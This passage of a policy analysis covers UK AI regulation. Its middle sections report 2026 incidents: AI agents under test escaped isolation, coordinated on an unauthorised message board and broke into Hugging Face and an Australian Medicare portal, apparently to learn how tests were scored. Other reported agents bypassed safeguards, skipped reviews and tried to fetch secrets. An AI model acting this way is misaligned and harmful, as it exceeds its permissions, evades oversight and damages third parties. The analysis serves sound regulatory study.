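Many of the regulators that deal with AI are not members of the forum. In DSIT's hiring case, the ICO is a member but the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is not. The MHRA is not a member either, although an AI scribe that records patients raises questions for both it and the ICO. If a bank's lending model goes wrong, the FCA and the ICO can discuss it at the forum, but the PRA is not a member. Regulators outside the forum can still talk to those inside it, and the white paper's central government team was supposed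 to look for problems across every remit. But they miss the forum's regular joint work, and regulators that rarely deal with each other may take longer to recognise that they are looking at the same fault.

The forum's AI and Digital Hub was meant to help companies deal with overlapping rules before anything went wrong. It began in April 2024 as a one-year pilot, with about £2 million from the government. A company with a new AI or digital product could submit a question that involved at least two of the four members and get one free, joint answer. The hub also published anonymised versions of some answers for other companies to use.

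The answers were informal, so a company could not treat one as approval. Quantum Talent, the seller of the hiring tool, could have asked how data protection and consumer law applied to its product, but its most important question was whether the tool discriminated, and the regulator responsible for discrimination was not part of the hub. The service would also have done little about Grok, because it relied on companies to come forward, and xAI would have had to ask for advice about a feature that later drew two investigations.

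### Gaps, waiting and conflicting demands

Coordination between regulators can fail because none of them has authority over a problem, because several have authority but each leaves the problem to the others, or because several act and give a company incompatible instructions.

The Grok case mainly shows a gap in regulation. Ofcom could investigate the platform that spread the pictures but not the standalone service that made them. The ICO could partly fill this gap by investigating xAI over its use of people's photographs. The gap would be wider if a chatbot gave someone instructions for self-harm in a private conversation without searching the web. As Ofcom described the Act in February, it did not cover such an answer, and the ICO would have had little basis to act unless the developer had also mishandled personal data.

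Little suggests that the regulators waited for each other. Two days after Ofcom first contacted X, the ICO publicly confirmed that it had contacted the companies, and it opened its formal investigation 22 days after Ofcom's. Both cases have been slow, but Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months, and it has to give X a fair hearing whether or not another regulator is involved. Intense publicity also put pressure on the regulators not to wait. A less visible fault, such as a lending model that miscalculates some applicants' incomes, would put much less pressure on any regulator to act first.

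There is also no public evidence that the regulators made conflicting demands, though such conflicts could arise. Ofcom might want a chatbot company to verify users' ages and keep their requests to detect abuse, while the ICO might object that the company was collecting more personal data than it needed. The forum lets the two regulators agree on an acceptable method before either instructs the company. It can also help them decide who should lead when both have authority. If there is a gap in their powers, the forum can only report it to ministers.

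### Would a single AI regulator have done better?

The standard objection to putting one regulator in charge of AI is that this would move the boundaries between regulators without removing them. The new regulator would have to agree with the MHRA on who was responsible for software that reads brain scans, and with the PRA on who was responsible for lending models. In the Grok case, it would have had to work with Ofcom on the spread of the pictures and with the ICO on the photographs.

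The record supports much of this reply. The FSA supervised almost the whole financial industry, but it shared responsibility for financial stability with the Bank of England and the Treasury, and the three were poorly prepared when Northern Rock failed. The EU has one data protection law, but the court in Rome annulled OpenAI's fine because the case belonged with the Irish authority. In the Grok case, the European Commission can enforce the Digital Services Act against X across the whole EU, but it opened its investigation on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own, and national authorities still had to deal with data protection.

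But the reply addresses a complaint about overlaps, and the main problem with Grok was a gap in regulators' powers. A regulator with authority over the companies that develop general-purpose models could have investigated standalone Grok in January. Its remit would have overlapped with those of Ofcom and the ICO, but those two have shown they can manage an overlap reasonably well.

MPs led by Labour's Anneliese Dodds asked for a law that would make developers assess the risks of their products before release, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe*. Parliament could have either a new regulator or an existing one enforce it. For illegal images, extending Ofcom's remit would be quicker, because Ofcom already has the staff, the investigative powers and a working relationship with the ICO. The argument for extending Ofcom's remit is much weaker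 for dangers unrelated to online content. Even if ministers fully use their new power over chatbots, Ofcom will have no obvious authority over an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test.

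## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who had power to act

In the summer of 2026 several AI developers found that agents they were still training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. There was no deployer to hold responsible, so to respond, a public authority would have needed to hear about an intrusion, examine the model and, if the danger continued, order the developer to stop.

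### What the agents did

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a brief independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

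This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left the models with internet access, and Anthropic's account, summarised in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), suggests that the models had not set out to escape. Meta reported similar incidents, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

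In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The site was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that months had passed before anyone detected and disclosed the intrusion (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

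### What British and Australian law allowed

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so British regulators had little claim to the July case. A fairer test of British law would be a case in which the agents broke into an NHS trust's computers and read some files without interrupting anyone's treatment. The Medicare case in Australia is a real example of much the same problem.

| Law | Who must report the break-in | What the authorities could do to the developer |
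|---|---|---|
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (UK) | The operator of an essential service, if the incident significantly disrupts it | Nothing |
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 (UK) | The organisation that held the personal data | Demand information and restrict its use of the data, if the law applies to the test |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 (UK) | Nobody | Prosecute, if a person knew that the access was unauthorised |
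| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (Australia) | The operator of the infrastructure | Nothing, unless the developer also runs the infrastructure |
| Privacy Act 1988 (Australia) | The organisation that held the personal information, if serious harm is likely | Investigate and restrict its handling of the information |
| Criminal Code Act 1995 (Australia) | Nobody | Prosecute, if a person knew that the access was unauthorised |
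| Cyber Security Act 2024 (Australia) | Nobody, unless somebody pays a ransom | Review the incident afterwards and demand documents |

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations are Britain's main cyber security law for essential services. They cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital service providers, according to the parliamentary debate in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Because treatment continued, the trust might have nothing to report under the Regulations. If it did report the break-in, its regulator could examine the trust's defences but not the model that got past them.

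Data protection law extends further, as it did with Grok. If the files named patients, the trust would normally have 72 hours to tell the ICO, which could then try to question OpenAI too. OpenAI might reply that a test run in America had nothing to do with the services it offers in Britain, and the Clearview case shows how long a dispute over jurisdiction can last. If the ICO won, it could order OpenAI to delete the patients' records, but it could not forbid further tests of the same agents simply because they were dangerous.

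Hacking is a crime in both countries, but the basic offences require a person who knows the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who learned of an intrusion and let it continue.

Australia's infrastructure law requires the companies that run infrastructure to report the most serious incidents within 12 hours and others within 72. In an emergency, it also lets ministers direct those companies, but a developer whose agent attacks from outside is not one of them. The Privacy Act would not apply to the agent's access to the Medicare portal if the agent saw only statistics that identified nobody.

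The Cyber Security Act 2024 is more promising, because it created a Cyber Incident Review Board that can examine attacks involving novel methods. The board can demand documents from an organisation that refuses to provide them voluntarily, although it might struggle to enforce a demand against a company whose records are in America. It makes recommendations without assigning blame, and it cannot stop a developer using a model.

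The reporting duties in the table fall on the victim, and the British authorities asked nothing of developers in their May 2026 statement to banks. But a victim cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. The developer has the agent's logs and may be the only one who can tell where the attack came from, yet none of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack merely because its agent was responsible.

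A reporting duty on developers would not have brought immediate notice either. A 24-hour deadline starting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July would have passed five days after Hugging Face's own announcement. Anthropic found intrusions from as far back as April only when it looked for them in July. The law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests. Baker similarly said that mandatory reporting needs proper oversight of what agents are doing as they run.

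### Australia's choice of existing laws

Australia had considered putting duties on developers. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human control and records that outsiders could check. The proposal treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody could foresee all their uses.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended in 2025 that ministers pause the guardrails until they had looked for gaps in existing law. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails and chose to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators. It also promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise ministers and regulators. Like AISI in Britain, the institute would have no power to give developers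 orders.

The Australian argument is much the same as DSIT's. It is reasonable when applied to hospitals and employers that use AI, because consumer, privacy and discrimination law already apply to them. The Medicare intrusion was different because the agency could become a victim without buying or using an OpenAI product. The guardrails might not have prevented the intrusion, but they could have given a regulator a legal reason to ask how OpenAI kept control of its agents.

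### AISI's access to models

AISI probably knows more about frontier models than any British regulator, but it tests them before release only if their developers agree. Its research covers the kind of behaviour that caused the incidents. AISI calls it "cheating" when a model pursues something outside its task or breaks a rule it was given. It has suggested that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging.

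Governments can also end this access. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, so AISI lost access to the models ministers most wanted to understand. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption is a strong reason not to build a safety system that depends on AISI, because a political decision in Washington could cut Britain off from its best information.

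A statutory right to test models would help, but only up to a point. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the American government still forbade the testing, the developer would have to choose which government to obey, and might withdraw its product from Britain. Compulsory testing could also make companies more guarded with AISI's staff. But voluntary cooperation is least dependable when a test is likely to delay a profitable release, so a legal right would be most useful in the most important cases.

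Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq. The government preferred to spend more on the institute. In October it announced an extra £120 million for AISI to pay for more staff and tests, 12 times the £10 million that regulators received for AI in 2024. It also announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

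AISI also passes on what it learns. A government witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the institute complemented the regulators, and described regular contact with Ofcom. This is useful where a regulator can act on the information, but Ofcom could not easily act on a warning about agents that break into other companies' computers.

In his October speech, Narayan told developers "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", as ITPro reports. This advice is not legally binding, and a developer could have followed it and still caused the July attack, because the agents did their damage during a test.

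### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before October

The government's main opportunity to change the law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the NIS Regulations and had little to do with frontier AI when ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that the bill would extend the regulations to medium and large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and firms that control large amounts of electricity demand. Regulators could also designate important suppliers as "critical" and make them meet security standards, much as the Treasury can designate technology suppliers in finance.

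An organisation covered by the bill would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Ministers could order regulators and the organisations they supervise to respond to threats to national security. Serious breaches would carry penalties linked to turnover.

The bill did not make clear whether any of this applied to AI developers. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. They explained in the amendment papers for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that they wanted to find out whether the definition already included language models and AI agents. A developer covered by the definition would be responsible for the security of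 its own service, which is different from having to stop its agents attacking somebody else's.

Other MPs wanted ministers to have much stronger powers. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch", which would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the plan. British data centres would have had to install the equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have had to give data centres as much notice as possible, so that the centres could challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

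The government rejected the idea of a kill switch. It would fill a gap if a dangerous agent were running in a British data centre, but it could not stop one running in America. It could also cut off a hospital's records if the same building hosted them, and even a short court hearing might take longer than the attack.

Lord Birt instead proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because he thought the bill's 12 infrastructure sectors left out too much of the economy. The government opposed a single regulator but kept enlarging the bill, which gained 64 government amendments in the Lords. By then DSIT no longer existed, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had taken over the bill.

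By early September ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Narayan's plans of 12 October were more modest. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises them as better protection for essential services, work on responding to incidents involving autonomous agents, and a look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. The government intended to settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and essential service operators.

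### The amendment on AI agents

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords added it to the bill. It would let ministers gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, to understand them and prevent others. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes wide powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

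Smith also explains that the clause could bring a foreign developer within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its AI model. The same could happen to a developer whose freely downloadable model another company has built on. This could be a significant change for companies like the developer in the bank lending example, which had no duties under financial law.

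Much depends on secondary legislation, the more detailed regulations that ministers make under Act. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* confirms that these will follow, together with a consultation with industry. Until then, the trigger gives only a rough idea of what the clause will cover:

| Case | Likely position |
|---|---|
| An energy company loses control of its own agent, which cuts off some customers | This fits the clause well |
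| A developer loses control of an agent during a test, and the agent disrupts a hospital | The trigger fits, but the developer may fall outside the clause if it supplies nothing to an essential service |
| An agent under test breaks into a company that provides no essential service | Doubtful, even though this is closest to the Hugging Face attack |
| An agent tries to copy a company's passwords, but the company's defences stop it | Probably outside the clause, because no incident occurred |
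| A criminal tells an agent to attack a water company, and it obeys | Outside the clause, because the agent did what its user wanted |

The last case is already a practical concern. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If people directed those attacks, nobody had lost control of an agent, so the new clause would not help ministers investigate the model. An essential service would still have to report a significant attack under the rest of the bill.

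MPs debated the bill, which was not yet law, on 24 November. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would capture, and he replied that he might have to write to her. The clause was designed after a summer of incidents, so it ought to have come with an example. His answer suggests that the government had not settled whether incidents like those at Hugging Face and Medicare would count.

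### Too little reach or too much discretion

Jack Miller, the chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, argues in *Cyber security* that the clause is too narrow, because a company cannot lose oversight of an agent if it never had any. When HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where staff would probably have missed them without the monitoring.

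His argument about the wording is clever but not conclusive, because the trigger also covers loss of control, and a court might not let a company benefit from never having monitored its agents. He is more persuasive about near misses. HelmGuard's agent caused no incident, so under the bill the company could choose whether to report the attempt. Near misses are valuable because they show what an agent is inclined to do before it succeeds. Without shared reports, twenty companies might each block the same model once and not learn that the others had.

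Miller sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but ministers have said much the same. Narayan's October plans included near misses, and Burnham has since called for developers to report incidents promptly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. The clause as Miller describes it lets the government ask questions after an incident, which is much less useful if the developer does not have to report it.

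Smith objects that the clause gives ministers too much discretion over companies anywhere in the world, after very little scrutiny. The government tabled it at the last main stage for amendments, nearly a year after introducing the bill. She also worries about access to technology. Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for defence. In October AI tools revealed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, and organisations around the world took sites offline for repairs. A country that got the best models late would be slower to find such flaws.

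She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK, and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. These delays predate the clause, so they cannot show what effect it would have. A power to investigate serious incidents should discourage releases less than a requirement to get permission for each release. But a developer that does not know who might inspect its model, or on what grounds, has a reason to launch elsewhere first.

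Both criticisms can be right, because Miller is mainly concerned with when the power applies and Smith with what ministers can do once it does. A better clause would require developers and essential services to report a defined set of incidents and near misses, and set clearer limits on inspections and sanctions. The secondary legislation could do some of this, but only within the powers the Act gives ministers.

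### How fast the models are changing

METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50 per cent "time horizon" of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

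In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

These figures are less precise than they look. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Test tasks also have clearer instructions and scoring than most real work. The doubling times are still useful for judging regulatory lag. The table shows the factor by which the horizon would grow during some of the delays in this history, at AISI's rate and at METR's slower long-run rate.

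| Step | Time taken | Doubling every 4.2 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, after the data breach | 10 days | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| The Crime and Policing Act, after Ofcom's first contact with X about Grok | 114 days | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, from its introduction to the November 2026 debate | 377 days | 7.7 times | 3.8 times |
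| Oversight of the first critical suppliers in finance, after the rules took effect | 558 days | 21 times | 7.2 times |

At METR's 89-day rate, the horizon would have grown about 19-fold while Parliament considered the cyber bill. A model with a horizon eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and the steps in the table took place in different years. But even at the slowest rate, a regulator that takes a year to examine one model will probably reach its decision after the developer has something considerably more capable.

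Delay matters less for a general duty than for a decision about a particular model. Parliament could, for example, require developers to report every break-in by their agents, and the duty would apply to next year's models without new wording. The government has already sped up some of its own work. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had cut the time departments take to fix known security weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

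## Laws and proposals that put duties on AI developers

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that put general duties of this kind on the companies that train frontier models and give a public body the power to enforce them. A government can therefore regulate through principles without leaving them to its existing regulators.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

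The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but one part applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. These developers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data, have a copyright policy, and inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. In the EU, the seller of the hiring tool in DSIT's example could demand this information.

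Developers have four further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, though it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. It must also:

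- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack

These are principles. The Act leaves open which tests a developer must run and how much risk is too much.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

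In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to persuade the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

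Suppose a developer that signed the Code has trained a model that is much better than its last one at finding security flaws. In simplified form, it would have to:

1. Write a safety framework that defines levels of risk in advance and the safeguards that each level calls for.
2. Consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people.
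3. Test the model for these dangers, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff.
4. Compare the results with the levels in its framework. If the hacking ability is too dangerous, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. Send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for some other harms.

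The framework that an AI developer gives the EU's AI Office resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, because the company writes the detailed test that it then has to pass. But the FDA has to approve a plan before the company can use it, whereas the AI Office doesn't have to approve the framework. A developer could set lenient thresholds, and the AI Office would have to notice and object.

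The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

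Only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so a developer could not move its case to another country by opening an office there. The Rome court's reasoning on ChatGPT seemed to allow such a move under data protection law.

By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge them by results. The Commission took almost two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, opening the case in December 2023 and imposing a €120 million fine in December 2025. It could demand documents much sooner, and that might be more useful than a fine while a model is still on sale.

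The Act is weaker on harm during development. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under the Code, developers should consider risks throughout a model's life, so a developer that later sells a model in Europe should have examined what might go wrong in training. But if OpenAI had never intended to sell the model behind the July attack on Hugging Face, it could have argued that the Act did not apply. If the Code's five-day deadline had started on the day OpenAI discovered its agents' role, it would have expired nine days after Hugging Face's announcement.

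### California and New York

American states have relied more on disclosure. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and amendments then brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
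|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same training and revenue thresholds |
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
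| Who receives them | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws let the developer choose its own methods. In California, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects the model from theft. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also protect certain employees who raise concerns and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

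California's attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is an improvement, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The attack on Hugging Face may not count as an incident under California's SB 53. Several categories in the law's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. OpenAI would still have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did use an unauthorised message board when OpenAI meant to isolate them, but it is debatable whether that meets the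 definition. SB 53 also covers catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally, which ordinary product law misses. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk.

Neither state can order a developer to hold back a model simply because it is dangerous. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law left it out. The ban was the broadest principle in the bill and the one closest to medical device law.

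New York's legislature created an office for AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervised banks and insurers. Britain's Parliament could likewise have an existing regulator take on frontier AI, without creating a new body, if it gave that regulator the remit and staff.

### Proposals for a British regulator

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggested a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. For other problems, it suggested separate measures: defences against the misuse of AI tools for biological design, and updated law on copyright, discrimination and AI agents. Anderljung also worked on the paper by Schuett and colleagues, so the two proposals are not independent support for the same idea.

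Their history of British policy helps explain the gap they want to fill. From around 2012, some people in Britain worried about catastrophic risks from AI, but regulators and legislators mostly discussed bias and discrimination. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government accepted that relying on sector regulators could lead to contradictory approaches and overlapping remits. But a frontier developer may instead have no regulator with authority over catastrophic risks.

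In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a much wider law. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a bill that would cover the whole supply chain, from design to use, with heavier duties for riskier systems. Everyone in the chain would have to take care, in proportion to their role, to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance. A single independent body would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the law.

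The committee also wanted to prohibit some uses of AI after public consultation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists three candidates: subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence.

This would help Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant in DSIT's example. The foreign developer would have its own duty to look for bias in the hiring records, and she would have one body to complain to. The ICO, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be right about privacy, but the committee was also considering dangers outside the ICO's remit.

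### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated more on frontier developers. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but it emerged that each company used different safety thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them.

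The committee published its report on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table compares them with laws in the EU and California.

| Gap in the UK | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Developers set risk levels under the Code | The law defines catastrophic risk, but developers set thresholds |
| Legal power to get access to models | The Commission can test them | None |
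| Independent checks of safety claims | The Code normally calls for outside evaluators | Developers disclose how far they used outsiders |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Partial | Risk summaries for internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Report to the AI Office | Published report at release |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | None |
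| Safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Freely downloadable models with systemic risk have the same safety duties as others | No separate safeguards |
| Liability and redress | The Act creates no right to compensation | No general right for victims to sue under the law |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, under general EU law | Yes, for certain employees |

The EU and California laws both leave gaps, and both let developers decide much of what counts as an acceptable risk. The committee wanted ministers to decide instead, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits ministers set.

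The Society for Computers & Law says the proposed powers would let the regulator require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. A material change to a model or its safeguards would trigger a new assessment. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. These powers would cover the summer's agent incidents much better than American disclosure law, because the regulator could act before a model was on sale.

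The committee thought a regulator alone would not be enough. It recommended five complementary approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for the public, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is a principle and the targeted laws could include detailed rules, so the proposal is close to Black's tiered rulebook, with a regulator whose remit includes developers.

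### The government's response

The government replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights shortly after the 14 November deadline. The Society for Computers & Law reports that ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for AISI, and said they would keep the existing framework under review. Governments normally have two months to answer a committee, so a reply to "Guardrails for growth" would be due in January 2027.

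Burnham describes his own plans in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He is setting up and will chair a Cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards. He accepts much of the Commons committee's diagnosis, including the need for prompt incident reports and independent checks. However, he is asking developers to cooperate with AISI and has not announced a law requiring them to.

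Before the reports, a government witness had told a UK parliamentary committee that "static forms of regulation" might be poorly suited to AI, and gave the AI Growth Lab as an example of a more flexible approach. Like DSIT's earlier case for waiting, this is an argument against detailed rules, but a weak argument against a broad duty to prevent harm.

### Authority over foreign developers

The Commons committee itself accepted that American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could not send inspectors into a Californian data centre. It would have most influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and might end up regulating that company more strictly than its rivals.

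Parliament could attach duties to selling a model in the UK, as the EU has done for its own market. A developer would then have to choose between providing its safety evidence and giving up British customers. The EU has more influence than Britain because developers would lose more customers by leaving its market. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the UK lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry. The most practical British law would therefore require evidence that developers already produce for the EU's AI Office, and add requirements only where the EU's are inadequate.

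A regulator cannot use market access to influence a developer that sells nothing in Britain. Chinese companies increasingly release models that anyone can download, and a British business can run one on its own computers without dealing with the developer. The regulator could restrict what that business does, but a criminal would ignore the restrictions. An international agreement would be more useful, although the committee was right that Britain should not wait for one before regulating the companies it can reach.

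### Scarce expertise and companies' own evidence

Solicitors at the law firm Brabners doubt that one body could understand AI in every industry. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, argue that a single regulator risks a one-size-fits-all approach, because sectors such as medicine and legal services use AI very differently. This is a good objection to giving a new body the MHRA's work on brain-scan software. It applies much less to a regulator that examines whether a frontier model can help someone build a biological weapon, because that work requires knowledge of the model and of biology, whichever industry buys the model.

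A new regulator would still struggle to find staff, because it would compete with AISI for the same people. The Commons committee wanted to keep the two bodies separate, presumably so that developers could still speak freely to AISI, but dividing responsibility also carries risks, as Northern Rock showed. The law should at least specify what AISI must tell the regulator and how quickly the regulator must respond.

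Even a well-staffed regulator would still depend heavily on developers for information, because they know which tests they ran, which results they left out and how a model behaved during training. The committee proposed independent verification with meaningful access to the model, backed by protection for whistleblowers. Former employees had described contracts and financial pressures that discouraged staff from speaking up. An outside evaluator can check a reported score, but an employee may be the only person who knows that the company stopped testing when the results became unfavorable.

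Independence also depends on who hires the evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays, an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to give favorable findings. A regulator could reduce this incentive by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer. TÜV Rheinland's certification of fraudulent breast implants shows that an outside assessor can achieve little without examining the product closely.

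### Regulatory capture

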